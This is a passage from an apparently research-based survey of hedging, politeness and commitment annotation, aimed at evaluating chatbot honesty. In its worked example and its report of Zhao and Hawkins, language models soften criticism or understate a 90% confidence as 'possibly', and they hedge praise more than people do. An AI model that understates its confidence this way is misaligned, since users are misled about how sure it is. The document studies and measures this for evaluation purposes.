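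The cautious group is easy to overlook because the French participants were asked only about tact or doubt. These speakers were protecting their own face, and they understated the risk at least as often as the tactful speakers did. Goffman had described the same defensive habit in people who qualify claims about themselves. A model's "possibly" could likewise come from training that penalised confident mistakes and have nothing to do with the user's feelings.

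### Bad news in people's own words

Participants who must choose from seven probability phrases can soften bad news only by changing the probability, but people writing freely can soften it in other ways and seem to prefer those ways.

Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, asked people to imagine being a medical specialist and write a letter about a diagnosis such as multiple sclerosis. Some wrote to the patient and others to the patient's family doctor, whose face the news hardly threatens. Half of the scenarios described the specialist as certain and half as uncertain. They expected letters to patients to contain more hedges. In the 200 letters they analysed, uncertain writers used an average of 5.58 hedges and certain writers 2.97, but the addressee made no statistically significant difference (p = .080). Letters to patients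 did contain more phrases such as "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry", with an average of 1.24 compared with 0.43 in letters to doctors, and were about 20 words longer.

An earlier experiment by Holtgraves and Perdew (2016), which Clelland and Haigh describe, had a similar result. Participants had to suggest that a friend was failing at university because of drinking and partying. They seldom used words like "possibly", even when speaking to the friend directly, but instead became more indirect, with remarks such as "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often".

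The letters suggest that hedges are better evidence of doubt than the French listeners assumed, and they are closer to a chatbot's situation than a list of seven phrases is. But they don't rule out tactful hedging. The writers used slightly more hedges to patients, and the experiment was designed to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed a small one. Clelland and Haigh also note that the writers had time to edit and felt no immediate social pressure. Writers who were certain still used about three hedges per letter, so an evaluator can't infer doubt just because a hedge is present.

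Another 200 people each read one of the letters and estimated the probability that the patient had the disease. They gave lower estimates when the writer had been uncertain (63% on average, against 70%). Their estimates did not differ significantly between letters addressed to the patient and letters addressed to the doctor, so the apologies had apparently not obscured the diagnosis. Evaluators should not count "unfortunately" and "I'm sorry to say" as hedges, because a model can use them to be considerate without weakening its claim.

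### "Some people hated your poem"

"Some" raises the same problem as "possibly". It usually suggests "not all", because a speaker who knew that everyone loved a poem would normally say so. Linguists call this a scalar inference, in which choosing a weaker word suggests that the stronger one doesn't apply. But a speaker who knows that everyone hated the poem might still say "some people hated it" to be kind.

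In *When some is actually all*, Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009) asked 53 students to imagine that a poetry club had discussed their poem in their absence. When a member said that "some people loved your poem", 83% of the students concluded that not everyone had loved it. When the member said that "some people hated your poem", only 58% concluded that not everyone had hated it.

Another possible explanation, besides politeness, is that a poet who hears that some people hated a poem may already have reason enough to abandon it, and so may not care whether "some" means "all". To test this, the researchers asked another 120 students how likely a speaker would be to say "some" if all six people on a trip had loved or hated how it was organised. The listener either had organised the trip or was only thinking of recommending it. When the listener was the organiser, the rating on a ten-point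 scale rose from 4.1 for "loved" to 5.6 for "hated". Otherwise it rose only from 3.9 to 4.3, which was not statistically significant. People clearly expected the speaker to soften the bad news only when it concerned the listener.

Researchers disagree about how listeners process such remarks. In *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts*, a follow-up from 2011, Bonnefon, De Neys and Feeney argued that a threat to face leads listeners to interpret "some" as "some and possibly all", and that they take longer to reach this interpretation. Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, replied that listeners understand the speaker to mean "not all" and then don't believe it. They repeated the experiment with a speech in place of the poem, and showed the sentence and the question on separate screens to time each one. Of the participants told that some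 people hated the speech, 45% thought everybody might have hated it, while 32% of those told that some people loved it thought everybody might have loved it. The threat to face had no detectable effect on how long participants took to read the sentence, but it made them slower to answer the question.

In a second study they added that the speaker had talked to everyone in the audience. Only 12.5% of people now thought that everyone might have loved the speech, while 45% again thought that everyone might have hated it. This fits the disbelief account well. Knowing that the speaker has all the facts lets a listener interpret good news more precisely, but it doesn't help a listener who doubts the speaker's candour. The timing evidence is weaker because some of the crucial comparisons were not statistically significant.

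The dispute matters to an evaluator because it affects whether the model or the user gets the credit when the user works out the truth from a hedge. Suppose the user reads "possibly" and correctly concludes that the error is very likely. If polite hedges have a stronger meaning in criticism, the model conveyed its opinion in a conventional way. But if the user understood a weak claim and distrusted it, the user got to the truth despite the model. Bonnefon and colleagues' own participants leaned towards the harsher verdict. Mazzarella and colleagues point out that those participants rated "some" as dishonest when the speaker knew the answer was "all", even when they also thought it considerate.

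The effect may be less general than these experiments suggest. *Politeness and Honesty Contribute Additively to the Interpretation of Scalar Expressions* (Feeney and Bonnefon, 2012) found it for "or" in two groups of students, who were less ready to conclude "but not both" when a publisher threatened an author with one penalty or another. But *Different scalar terms are affected by face differently* (Terkourafi, Weissman and Roy, 2020) tested eight types of scalar term in short stories and failed to reproduce it. In that experiment, "some" and "or" reliably suggested "not all" and "not both" whether the news was good or bad. The two papers defined threats to face differently, so their results may not contradict each other directly. An evaluator should still hesitate to assume that every softened criticism is meant more strongly than it is worded.

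Feeney and Bonnefon also found that people who rated themselves as more honest were more likely to interpret "or" as "one or the other but not both", whether the news was good or bad. Human graders who consider themselves more honest may therefore read a model's hedges differently from their colleagues, so a disagreement between graders doesn't necessarily mean that one of them was careless.

### Informativeness against kindness

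Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, turned the conflict between candour and kindness into a mathematical model. It belongs to a family called rational speech act models, in which speakers choose words by predicting what a listener will conclude, and listeners work backwards from the words to the speaker's reasons. Leaving aside a small cost for longer sentences, the simpler version of their speaker gives each possible utterance w a score:

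U(w) = φ × ln P(s | w) + (1 − φ) × E[V | w]

Here s is the true state of affairs, and P(s | w) is the probability the listener assigns to it after hearing w. The logarithm of this probability measures informativeness and falls steeply as w leads the listener away from the truth. V is how much the listener values a state of affairs, so E[V | w] is how good the listener expects things to be after hearing w. The weight φ runs from 0 for a speaker who cares only about kindness to 1 for one who cares only about informing.

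In an invented example, a reviewer is certain that the revenue table counts some customers twice. A sound table has a value of 1 and a faulty one has a value of 0. The example assumes that a flat statement leaves the listener 95% sure of the error, "possibly" leaves them 57% sure, and silence leaves them 10% sure. With φ = 0.3, the score for "possibly" is 0.3 × ln 0.57 + 0.7 × 0.43, or about 0.13. The accompanying table gives the scores for three reviewers with different priorities.

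| Reply | φ = 0.8 | φ = 0.3 | φ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The table counts some customers twice." | **−0.03** | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| "Some customers are possibly counted twice." | −0.36 | **0.13** | 0.33 |
| No mention of the error | −1.66 | −0.06 | **0.58** |

The frank reviewer states the error, the kindest one keeps quiet, and the one in between says "possibly" despite having no doubt. With these numbers, "possibly" scores highest when φ is between about 0.21 and 0.43. The model also includes some randomness, so a higher score makes an utterance more likely but not certain. At a moderate setting, with the scores multiplied by 5, the reviewer in the middle would say "possibly" about 51% of the time, state the error flatly 29% of the time and omit it 20% of the time.

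A reviewer who cares only about informing but is just 57% sure of the error would also do best to say "possibly", because the word leaves the listener 57% sure as well. This case goes slightly beyond the original model, in which the speaker knows the truth. A reviewer who is certain but gentle therefore says the same thing as one who is frank but doubtful. An evaluator can't infer both how sure a speaker is and how much the speaker cares about kindness from a single reply, so the evaluator has to find out one of them in some other way. For a model, the obvious way is to measure its confidence separately.

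Yoon and colleagues found that the goals of being informative and being kind don't fully explain what people say. They showed 202 participants scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion of a piece of work, such as a poem, that deserves between zero and three hearts. The speaker wanted to be informative, to be kind, or both. Participants chose the speaker's reply by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the work was poor and the speaker had both goals, they often chose replies like "It wasn't terrible". The researchers' model reproduced this preference only after they added a third goal, to be seen as both honest and kind. It then explained 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% for the two-goal version, and remained clearly ahead after a statistical penalty for its extra complexity.

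In the condition with both goals, the fitted weights were 0.36 for informing, 0.11 for kindness and 0.54 for self-presentation. If those weights are right, much indirect criticism serves the speaker's image more than the listener's feelings. Eight possible replies are weak support for that conclusion, and none of them contained a hedge like "possibly". The weights also depend on the model's assumptions about what listeners infer.

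*Face Management and Negative Strengthening* (Gotzner and Mazzarella, 2021) found that listeners tend to take "not kind" to mean "rather mean", but are less inclined to take "not mean" to mean "rather kind". The speaker's power over the listener and the social distance between them had different effects on how listeners interpreted negated positive and negated negative adjectives. A model that calls a plan "not very clear" may therefore be criticizing it more firmly than the words suggest.

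### Language models hedge good news too

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave the same scenarios to language models. On the multiple-choice version, larger models came fairly close to the human pattern. The correlation with people's choices was 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.67 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, though only 0.41 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest models' choices barely resembled people's. The larger models also preferred "wasn't terrible" for poor work when asked to be both kind and informative. When asked only to be informative, they sometimes still softened their answers where people would have said the work was bad.

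The researchers then let 156 people and those three models answer in their own words. Other people compared the answers in pairs and preferred the model's in 66% of trials. Zhao and Hawkins could not explain this preference from the wording, and guess that evaluators may have picked whichever answer sounded nicer.

Two other language models sorted the answers by politeness strategy, and the researchers checked the sorting. As the quality of the work rose, people hedged less, were less indirect, and gave more open praise. The models being studied also praised better work more, but they continued to hedge it more than people did. Zhao and Hawkins suggest that training models to avoid harm may have caused the extra hedging, though they didn't test that explanation.

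When a model hedges its praise of excellent work, it has no bad news to soften, and the scenario gives it no reason for doubt, so the hedge may be only a habit of style. The experiments on people mostly leave out this possibility. A human listener who knows how tactful people talk could hear "I think this is quite strong" as disguised disappointment. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently, so an evaluator can give a current model several pieces of plainly good work and see how often it hedges. If it hedges its praise of nearly all of them, a hedge in its criticism is weak evidence of either tact or doubt.

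### Cues an evaluator can use

Of the cues, severity affects listeners most clearly. Double counting in a table meant for investors is serious, so a user will probably suspect tact in "possibly" more than they would in a remark about a typo. But the experiment on deafness shows only what patients assume, and doctors may be truly unsure about grave illnesses. An evaluator can therefore learn more from severity about how a user will take a hedge than about why the model produced it. People also disagree about what is severe. Bonnefon and Villejoubert had to exclude 131 participants who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness.

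An evaluator can also show the model the same revenue table twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. If the model says the bad news is "possibly" true for the user but "very likely" true for the stranger, the first hedge was probably protecting the user's face. If the hedge stays, the test is less informative. The model may be in doubt, but it may also be hedging out of habit or to guard against being wrong, which it could do no matter whose table it is.

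The evidence in a reply can sometimes show whether a hedge expresses doubt or tact. "Some customers are possibly counted twice, because two rows share a name but have different addresses" gives a reason for doubt that the evaluator can check against the spreadsheet. If the model had written that the two rows share a customer number and a payment date, the evidence would be too strong for "possibly", and courtesy or caution would better explain the hedge. But models can produce a plausible reason for almost any degree of confidence, and a cautious speaker may mention gaps in the evidence mainly to protect themselves. A missing reason means little, since short replies often leave reasons out.

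The actual reply names the table but gives no evidence about any customer. Its wording is consistent with tact, caution or habit. Doubt can explain only a small part of the hedge, since the model is 90% confident.

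## Writing the annotation scheme

An annotation scheme is a set of written instructions for labelling text, precise enough that two people working separately on the same reply should produce the same labels. Without one, an evaluator may treat "possibly" as a weak claim one day and as politeness another. Researchers have written schemes for hedges and for commitment, mostly to label news stories, scientific papers and web forums. None quite suits a chatbot's reply, but an evaluator can reuse most of their parts.

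### Sentence, marker or claim

Sentences are the easiest unit to label because their boundaries are clear. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) chose them for that reason in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. They asked 24 linguistics students to label emotions and judgements in TED talks, and found that the students struggled to mark where an evaluative expression started and stopped. Labelling whole sentences removed that problem, but the students still did not reach high agreement.

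One label per sentence would be too crude for the business-plan reply, because the second sentence both gives advice and reports an error, and "possibly" weakens only the report. Labelling individual markers is more precise, but a scheme that covered only hedges would miss the reply's firmest commitment, "This is a thoughtful plan", which contains no hedge.

Labelling claims avoids both problems but takes more work, because annotators have to write out each claim. FactBank, a corpus of news reports, offers a way to do this consistently. Its annotators labelled single words that stand for events, working from a neutral restatement of each event with negation and expressions of possibility removed. For the business plan, the restatement would be "The revenue table counts some customers twice." An honesty evaluation needs to label claims like this one, but also markers, because politeness often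 shows in small phrases.

### Hedges and their senses

Most annotation schemes for hedges start from a list of words. In 2014 Anna Prokofieva and Julia Hirschberg divided hedges into relational ones ("I think the ball is blue") and propositional ones ("The ball is sort of blue"), much as Prince and colleagues had separated shields from approximators. Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg used that division to organise a dictionary of 117 possible hedges in *Using Hedge Detection to Improve Committed Belief Tagging* (2018).

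Whether a hedge is relational or propositional depends on what it does in a sentence, but the dictionary classifies words on their own. It lists "possibly" as relational and "possible" as propositional. Yet "Some customers are possibly counted twice" and "It's possible that some customers are counted twice" commit a speaker to about the same thing, so an evaluator should label both hedges as relational.

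Many words on the list also have non-hedging meanings. "About" is a hedge in "about 10 million packages" but not in "We need to talk about Mark". Ulinski and Hirschberg (2019), in *Crowdsourced Hedge Term Disambiguation*, therefore gave each term a hedging definition and a non-hedging one. They showed crowd workers a highlighted word in a forum post and asked which definition fitted, an easier question than whether the word is a hedge. Five workers judged each of 20,683 instances, and the majority decided the label.

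The workers agreed 92.89% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of .751. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. (Cohen's kappa is for two annotators and Fleiss' is for more.) These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 71% agreement, so the raw percentage makes the agreement look stronger than it was. The work was still good. The two researchers labelled a sample themselves, with a kappa of .857, and the crowd's majority matched their final answers 96.65% of the time.

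The workers judged what words mean, though, not why anyone used them. The hedging sense of "think", to have an opinion or belief, fits a reviewer who writes "I think the table is wrong" to be gentle as well as one who writes it in doubt. Some words were also too subtle for a choice between two definitions. For example, "hear" is a hedge in "I heard that there was an arrest" but not in "I heard about the arrest". Ulinski and Hirschberg suggest a different task for "hear", "read" and "say".

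Chatbots write more like people on a forum than like scientists, so *A hedging annotation scheme focused on epistemic phrases for informal language*, by Mamani Sanchez and Vogel, is a useful supplement. They worked through 3,000 posts from a software company's forum and found 790 different hedging expressions, among them "dunno", "IMO" and "fingers crossed". The largest group was first-person phrases that disclaim knowledge, such as "I'm not sure". They set aside phrases like "I am not a techie" because these were tied to the forum's topic, but an evaluator of chatbots should keep the equivalents, such as "I'm not a lawyer" and "I can't see your accounts". They also separated conditionals that express doubt from those that don't, such as "If you have any questions, feel free to ask".

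Mamani Sanchez and Vogel's annotation links each hedge to the words it affects and to the person whose view it expresses, and it has a separate label for words that look like hedges but aren't. It does not grade certainty, and no independent judges had checked the labels. They name politeness as one reason for hedging but have no label for it, so "I'd suggest the following additional steps" goes into the same category as "I'm not sure", even if its writer was certain that the steps would work.

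The two lists also differ in what they count as a hedge. "Some" is one of the most common hedges in the forum study, with 396 instances, but the 117-term dictionary omits it. The sentence "Some customers are possibly counted twice" therefore contains two hedges under the forum study's scheme and one under the dictionary's. An evaluator who reports how often a model hedges needs to name the list used.

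### Whose commitment

A reply often reports other people's claims, and FactBank's designers took the most care in separating these from the author's own. *FactBank 1.0 Annotation Guidelines* (Saurí, 2008) defines a source as anyone who takes a position on whether an event happened. The author is always a source, and words such as "said" and "believes" introduce others. Sources can also be nested. When a journalist writes that Intel said a customer had discovered two flaws in a chip, the customer is certain of the flaws according to Intel, while the journalist takes no position. *Zero-Shot Belief* (2025), a test of language models on FactBank, divides the task into finding the source, linking it to the events it takes a position on, and labelling that position.

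Diab, Levin and colleagues used a simpler rule in *Committed Belief Annotation and Tagging*. They labelled only the writer's own beliefs and treated every reported claim as one the writer was not committed to. Ulinski and colleagues used a later version of this scheme, which has a separate label for reported beliefs.

Recording whose view each hedge expresses seems worth the extra work, because a model summarising a contract or a spreadsheet will probably attribute much more to others than the forum users did. Only 3.57% of hedges in the forum posts expressed the view of someone other than the writer, but forum users mostly talk about their own computers.

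As van Elswyk observed, speakers can also hedge by attributing a claim to someone else. If the model writes, "Your accountant says you have 2,000 customers," FactBank's rules label the accountant as certain and the model as uncommitted. Those labels are correct, but they leave out what readers infer. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) gives the example of a *New York Times* article stating that a company said its chairman had resigned. Readers will conclude that he did resign. If the model believes the accountant's figure is wrong, an evaluator should add a note that the model passed the claim on without correcting it.

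### How many grades

Diab and colleagues used three labels. "Committed belief" is for what the writer presents as strongly held, and "non-committed belief" is for what the writer could believe but doesn't believe strongly. "Not applicable" covers wishes, questions and requirements, and an evaluator can use it for advice such as "You might want to look again at the revenue table". "Non-committed belief" covers both "very likely" and "possibly", so an evaluator couldn't use it to show that the model had understated a 90% confidence.

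FactBank has finer grades. A source can treat an event as certain, probable or possible, whether as happening or as not happening, and can also leave its status open. Saurí has annotators choose among these by adding a continuation to the sentence and checking whether the result contradicts itself. The accompanying table shows the tests applied to the double counting.

| Grade | Wording | "... but it's possible that none are" | "... but probably none are" | "... but none are" |
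|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | "Some customers are counted twice" | Clashes | Clashes | Clashes |
| Probable | "Some customers are probably counted twice" | Fits | Clashes | Clashes |
| Possible | "Some customers are possibly counted twice" | Fits | Fits | Clashes |
| Uncommitted | "Your accountant says some customers are counted twice" | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The guidelines already list "possibly" as a marker of possibility, so the tests are more useful for phrases that no list contains, such as "I'd keep an eye on duplicates".

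The Linguistic Data Consortium's *FactBank 1.0* page gives a kappa of .81, which is high for such a subtle task but is weak evidence of agreement on hedges. De Marneffe and colleagues found that 57.6% of the labels were "certainly happening", 34.2% were fully open, and only about 5% were any of the probable or possible grades. With those proportions, two annotators could have disagreed about every hedged event, agreed about the rest, and still had a kappa of about .9.

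De Marneffe and colleagues also tested the grades on harder material, 642 FactBank sentences that included all the probable and possible events from its training portion. Ten untrained readers labeled each sentence according to their natural reading, and kappa fell from .81 to .53. It was .63 for "certainly happening", about .4 for both "probably" and "possibly", and only .12 for "possibly not". When the researchers merged the grades into positive, negative and unknown, kappa rose to .66, which means many of the disagreements were about degree. The .53 and .81 aren't directly comparable, because these readers had less training and could use their knowledge of the world, which FactBank's annotators had to ignore.

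Using fewer grades doesn't always help. The researchers also tried a five-point scale without separate grades for "probably not" and "possibly not", reasoning that "probably not" is logically equivalent to "possibly", but agreement fell. Someone who asks whether a discount is possible will give up if told "Probably not" but keep hoping if told "Possibly". Annotators should therefore write a negative claim as a negative and grade that, rather than converting it into a weak positive.

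*The CommitmentBank*, by de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, uses numerical ratings instead of named grades. The dataset contains 1,200 short passages from news, fiction and conversation. In each passage, a claim follows a verb such as "know" or "think" inside a question, a negation, a condition or an expression of possibility, where the speaker doesn't directly assert it. At least eight people read each passage and rated how certain the speaker was of the claim, from −3 (certain that it is false) to +3 (certain that it is true).

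People often commit themselves to a claim even when they ask a question or use a negation. Every rater gave +3 to a speaker who asked, "Did you know that wasps lay their eggs in ladybirds". *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) reproduces a passage in which the speaker doesn't believe that people should be allowed to carry guns in their vehicles. The average rating was −2.64, because raters understood the speaker to believe that this should not be allowed. A polite chatbot can likewise say "Did you notice that the table counts some customers twice?" or "I don't think the table is right yet". These are gentler than flat statements but still commit the model firmly, and an annotator who looked only for plain assertions would miss them.

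Jiang and de Marneffe report an overall Krippendorff's alpha of .53 for CommitmentBank. (Alpha is similar to kappa and can also handle ratings on a scale.) Alpha was .74 for 556 passages on which at least 80% of raters chose the same side of the scale, but those passages were selected for agreement, so .53 is a better guide to how well raters agree on the task.

One passage shows why an evaluator should keep the individual ratings. After hearing that a man had ballooned when he stopped working out on steroids, a speaker answers, "I didn't know it did that." Twelve people rated how certain the speaker was that steroids do this. Five answered 0, three gave negative ratings and four gave positive ones. The average is exactly 0, the same as if all twelve had agreed that the speaker was unsure.

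### Genuine and performed hesitancy

The commitment schemes leave out motives, and FactBank's designers did so deliberately. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) tries to capture something closer to motive by dividing uncertainty markers into genuine and performed ones.

Genuine markers connect a claim to evidence, as in "judging by the biopsy results", or to a degree of certainty, as in "might" and "possibly". Performed markers sound uncertain without identifying what is uncertain. Some are stock phrases about complexity, such as "deeply nuanced", and others refer to a viewpoint without naming it, such as "from a certain perspective".

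Bakhshi applied these categories to 225 argumentative texts: 75 by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model labelled the texts. The table gives the average number of markers per sentence and the ratio Bakhshi derived from them.

| Writers | Genuine markers | Performed markers | Bakhshi's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
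| Human experts | .283 | .057 | .267 |
| Other human writers | .182 | .058 | .172 |
| Language models | .242 | .114 | .217 |

The models used performed markers about once every nine sentences, twice the human rate. The rate did not differ significantly among the four models.

The ratio is less informative than the densities. Its formula is

ratio = genuine density / (performed density + 1)

and Bakhshi interprets a value above 1 as meaning that genuine markers outnumber performed ones. The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it is so much larger than the performed density that it swamps it. Experts score .267, well below 1, even though they used about five genuine markers for every performed one. Doubling the performed density from .057 to .114 lowers the ratio by only 5%. Dividing the average densities directly gives roughly 5.0 for experts, 3.1 for the other human writers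 and 2.1 for the models, which puts the models last instead of in the middle. An evaluator who wants to use this work should report the two densities and leave the ratio out.

There are also two reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The models were instructed to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers, whose texts were already published, had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks this probably reduced the models' performed hesitancy, but the instructions could just as well have increased it, since calling a question nuanced is an easy way to comply. Bakhshi also did not formally check the automatic labels against human annotators.

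The bigger problem is that the categories are named for whether the uncertainty is real but defined by wording. As with the gentle reviewer and the doubtful one, a model that is 90% confident and one that is 57% confident may both write "possibly", and Bakhshi's scheme labels both hedges "genuine". No category defined by wording can separate them. The scheme will also wrongly count a truly baffled person's answer as a performance if they say only that the question is deeply nuanced.

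Bakhshi accepts part of this, writing that the taxonomy measures surface markers and leaves the underlying states to close reading. But close reading wouldn't separate the two models either. "Specific" and "vague" would be safer names than "genuine" and "performed". With those names, the distinction is worth keeping, because a user can act on "Two rows share a name but have different addresses" but not on "Revenue reporting is deeply nuanced".

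### Two layers

Each of these schemes would give the hedged clause in the business-plan reply a different label.

| Scheme | Label for "some customers are possibly counted twice" |
|---|---|
| Ulinski and Hirschberg | "Possibly" is a relational hedge |
| Mamani Sanchez and Vogel | "Some" and "possibly" are single-word hedges, both expressing the writer's view |
| FactBank | The double counting is possible, according to the author |
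| Diab and colleagues | Non-committed belief |
| CommitmentBank's scale | Probably a little above 0 |
| Bakhshi | "Possibly" is a genuine marker |

None of the labels would change if the model had been 57% confident instead of 90%. The labels record what the model said, so they shouldn't depend on its confidence, but an evaluator therefore needs a separate place to record why the model may have said it.

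One solution is to label claims and markers in separate layers. This proposal combines parts of the existing schemes, and nobody has tested the combination.

In the claim layer, annotators write out each claim, name its source and grade the source's commitment as certain, probable, possible or uncommitted. They remove relational hedges such as "possibly" from the claim, because the grade replaces them, and keep propositional hedges such as "some". They label advice "not a claim" and include implied claims, marked as implied. Annotators use Saurí's continuation tests, but they should drop the FactBank rule of reading each sentence in isolation, because the user's question can change what a hedge does and a later sentence can strengthen an earlier one.

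| Claim or act | Source | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is thoughtful | Model | Certain |
| The user should look again at the revenue table | Model | Not a claim |
| The revenue table counts some customers twice | Model | Possible |

In the marker layer, annotators record each hedge or softening phrase, what it attaches to, its form, and its function. The function can be doubt, tact, self-protection or "can't tell". To choose one of the first three, an annotator must cite evidence beyond the marker itself, such as a reason given in the reply or a difference between the model's answers about the user's plan and its answers about a stranger's.

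| Marker | Attaches to | Form | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You might want to" | The advice | Softens a recommendation | Tact, since the reply has a reason to look and leaves the choice to the user |
| "some" | The error claim | Propositional hedge | Can't tell |
| "possibly" | The error claim | Relational hedge | Can't tell, though 90% confidence leaves little room for doubt |

"Might" needs care because it has several meanings. CommitmentBank's annotators separately labelled whether such words concerned likelihood, ability, permission or other circumstances. In "you might want to", the word concerns the user's choice, so it gets no relational label.

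Only the claim layer counts towards the honesty score. The model is 90% confident of the double counting, which fits "probable", but it claimed only that the double counting was "possible", so the claim is one grade too weak. That result doesn't change if the annotators later agree that "possibly" was tactful. The marker layer is for diagnosing the cause, since a model that understates its confidence out of tact needs a different fix from one that does so to protect itself.

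An annotator's judgment of one layer can still affect their judgment of the other. An annotator who senses tact may grade the claim higher, just as the French listeners gave "possibly" a higher probability when they thought the doctor was being tactful. It is therefore better to have different people label the two layers, and to tell those grading claims to judge what the user could hold the model to, not what the model probably meant. To save labour, an evaluator could label markers only for claims whose grade doesn't match the model's confidence.

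The grades are also coarse. "Probable" covers both 60% and 90%, so annotators should record the exact words of each claim so that finer comparisons are possible later.

### When annotators disagree about motive

Function labels, which mark whether a hedge expresses tact or doubt, will probably be the least reliable part of the scheme.

| | Ben: tact | Ben: doubt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: tact | 30 | 15 | 45 |
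| Ana: doubt | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

They agree on 75 hedges, so their raw agreement is .75. To find out how much of that chance could explain, suppose that each had handed out labels at random in the same proportions. Both would have said tact .45 × .40 = .18 of the time, and both would have said doubt .55 × .60 = .33 of the time, which adds up to .51. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance that they covered:

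κ = (.75 − .51) / (1 − .51) = .49

The correction matters even more when one label is rare. If Ana and Ben had both said doubt for 90 hedges and tact for two, and had disagreed on the other eight, with each saying doubt for four of them, they would have agreed on 92% of the hedges with a kappa of only .29. The 95.8% agreement that Diab and colleagues report is hard to interpret for this reason, because it includes words that both annotators left unlabelled and they don't report kappa.

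A kappa of .49 from only 100 hedges is also imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval of .32 to .66. It would be sensible to label a few hundred more hedges before deciding that the instructions have failed.

If the figure stays low, the annotators should first look at the 25 disagreements. These may have a common cause, such as hedges inside advice, which Ana always labels as tact and Ben as doubt. A new rule can fix that, and the annotators should then test it on hedges they haven't seen. If the disagreements have no pattern, more rules won't help, because the text doesn't show whether a hedge is tact or doubt.

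In that case the evaluator shouldn't have Ana and Ben talk until they agree, because the agreed label would be a guess that looked as reliable as the others. De Marneffe and colleagues, who had ten readers judge each FactBank sentence, argue that judgements about whether events happened are better treated as distributions than as single labels, and the same approach works here. The evaluator can report that both annotators saw tact in 30% of the hedges and at least one did in 55%. The range is wide, but it reflects their actual disagreement. Having both annotators label the same hedges also guards against mistaking a difference between annotators for one between models. Ana found tact in 45% of the hedges and Ben in 40%, a gap that might have been reported as a difference between models if each had labelled a different one.

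Evaluators could also replace the question about motive with one that annotators can answer from the text alone, such as whether the reply specifies what is uncertain. Imamovic and colleagues gave their students an "Ambiguous" label for sentences where more than one category applied, and "can't tell" has a similar use. If annotators choose "can't tell" for most hedges, the evaluator needs more than the replies to classify them.

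A high kappa would not prove the labels right either. If Ana and Ben both assume that chatbots soften bad news, they will agree about most hedges, whatever caused the models to hedge. The comparison with a stranger's table would be better evidence about the "possibly" in the business-plan reply.

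## Choosing corpora and tools that find hedges and stance markers

Two annotators can label every marker in a few hundred replies, but a large evaluation may involve tens of thousands, so software has to do most of the labelling. Plenty of labelled text and ready-made tools exist, but nearly all the text comes from people writing biology papers, editing Wikipedia or teaching each other algebra. A tool that does well on such text can fail on a chatbot's reply in ways its published score doesn't reflect.

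### What the corpora label

BioScope (2008) covers radiology reports, biology papers and abstracts. Its annotators marked words that express speculation or negation, along with the scope of each word, which is the part of the sentence it affects. An evaluator of honesty can use the scope to see which claim a hedge weakens. In the business-plan reply, the scope of "possibly" would include the double counting but not the praise.

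The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a competition in hedge detection, used biology text labelled in the same way and added text from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors discourage "weasel words", phrases such as "some people say" that seem to support a claim without naming anyone who makes it. A writer can use these phrases while being completely confident in the claim, so a detector trained on them would help find "many experts agree" in a chatbot's reply but would be a poor guide to the chatbot's uncertainty.

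Both resources transfer badly to conversation. *You might think about slightly revising the title* (Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell, 2022) points out that academic writers rarely use "I think" and almost never give instructions, both of which chatbots often do. Its data are recordings of 24 American teenagers who took turns tutoring each other in algebra. The labels separate "subjectivizers" such as "I think", propositional hedges such as "kind of", and apologies that soften a correction, as in "Oh sorry six b." The apologies are clearly a matter of tact, but the other two labels describe a hedge's form, not its motive. A non-disclosure agreement prevents the researchers from releasing the data, though their code is public.

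Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024), in *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, labelled hedges in 63 retellings of a Roadrunner cartoon, told from memory to a listener. The resulting Roadrunner-Hedge corpus labels which words are hedges but doesn't record why the speakers used them. The hedges include "just", "like", "or something" and even "springy", and a chatbot would use few of these when writing about a revenue table. A second coder labelled a tenth of the transcripts and agreed almost perfectly (kappa .985).

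The Stanford Politeness Corpus, described in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013), labels requests only for politeness. The requests come from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Five annotators rated each one on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining it as an email from a co-worker. The scores average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Requests that express thanks average 0.87 and those with "could you" or "would you" average 0.47, but those with hedges average only 0.14. Some 28% of hedged requests fall in the politest quarter, barely more than the 25% expected by chance. Brown and Levinson were right to list hedges among the tools of politeness, but counting hedges is a poor way to measure courtesy.

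Only the Brexit Blog Corpus has separate labels for tact and doubt. Vasiliki Simaki, Carita Paradis and colleagues built it from blog posts about the 2016 referendum, and two annotators labelled its utterances for ten kinds of stance, including uncertainty, certainty and "tact/rudeness". An utterance can have several labels. Tact/rudeness is among the rarest categories, and it combines opposites. It also applies to a whole utterance, so it wouldn't show whether a particular "possibly" was tactful.

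| Corpus | Text | Size | What the labels show |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioScope | Medical and biological writing | Over 20,000 sentences | Doubt |
| CoNLL-2010 | Biology papers and Wikipedia | About 40,000 sentences | Doubt, or vagueness about sources |
| Stanford Politeness Corpus | Online requests | 10,957 requests | Tact |
| Peer-tutoring data | Teenagers' speech | 23,156 clauses | Form of hedge, plus softening apologies |
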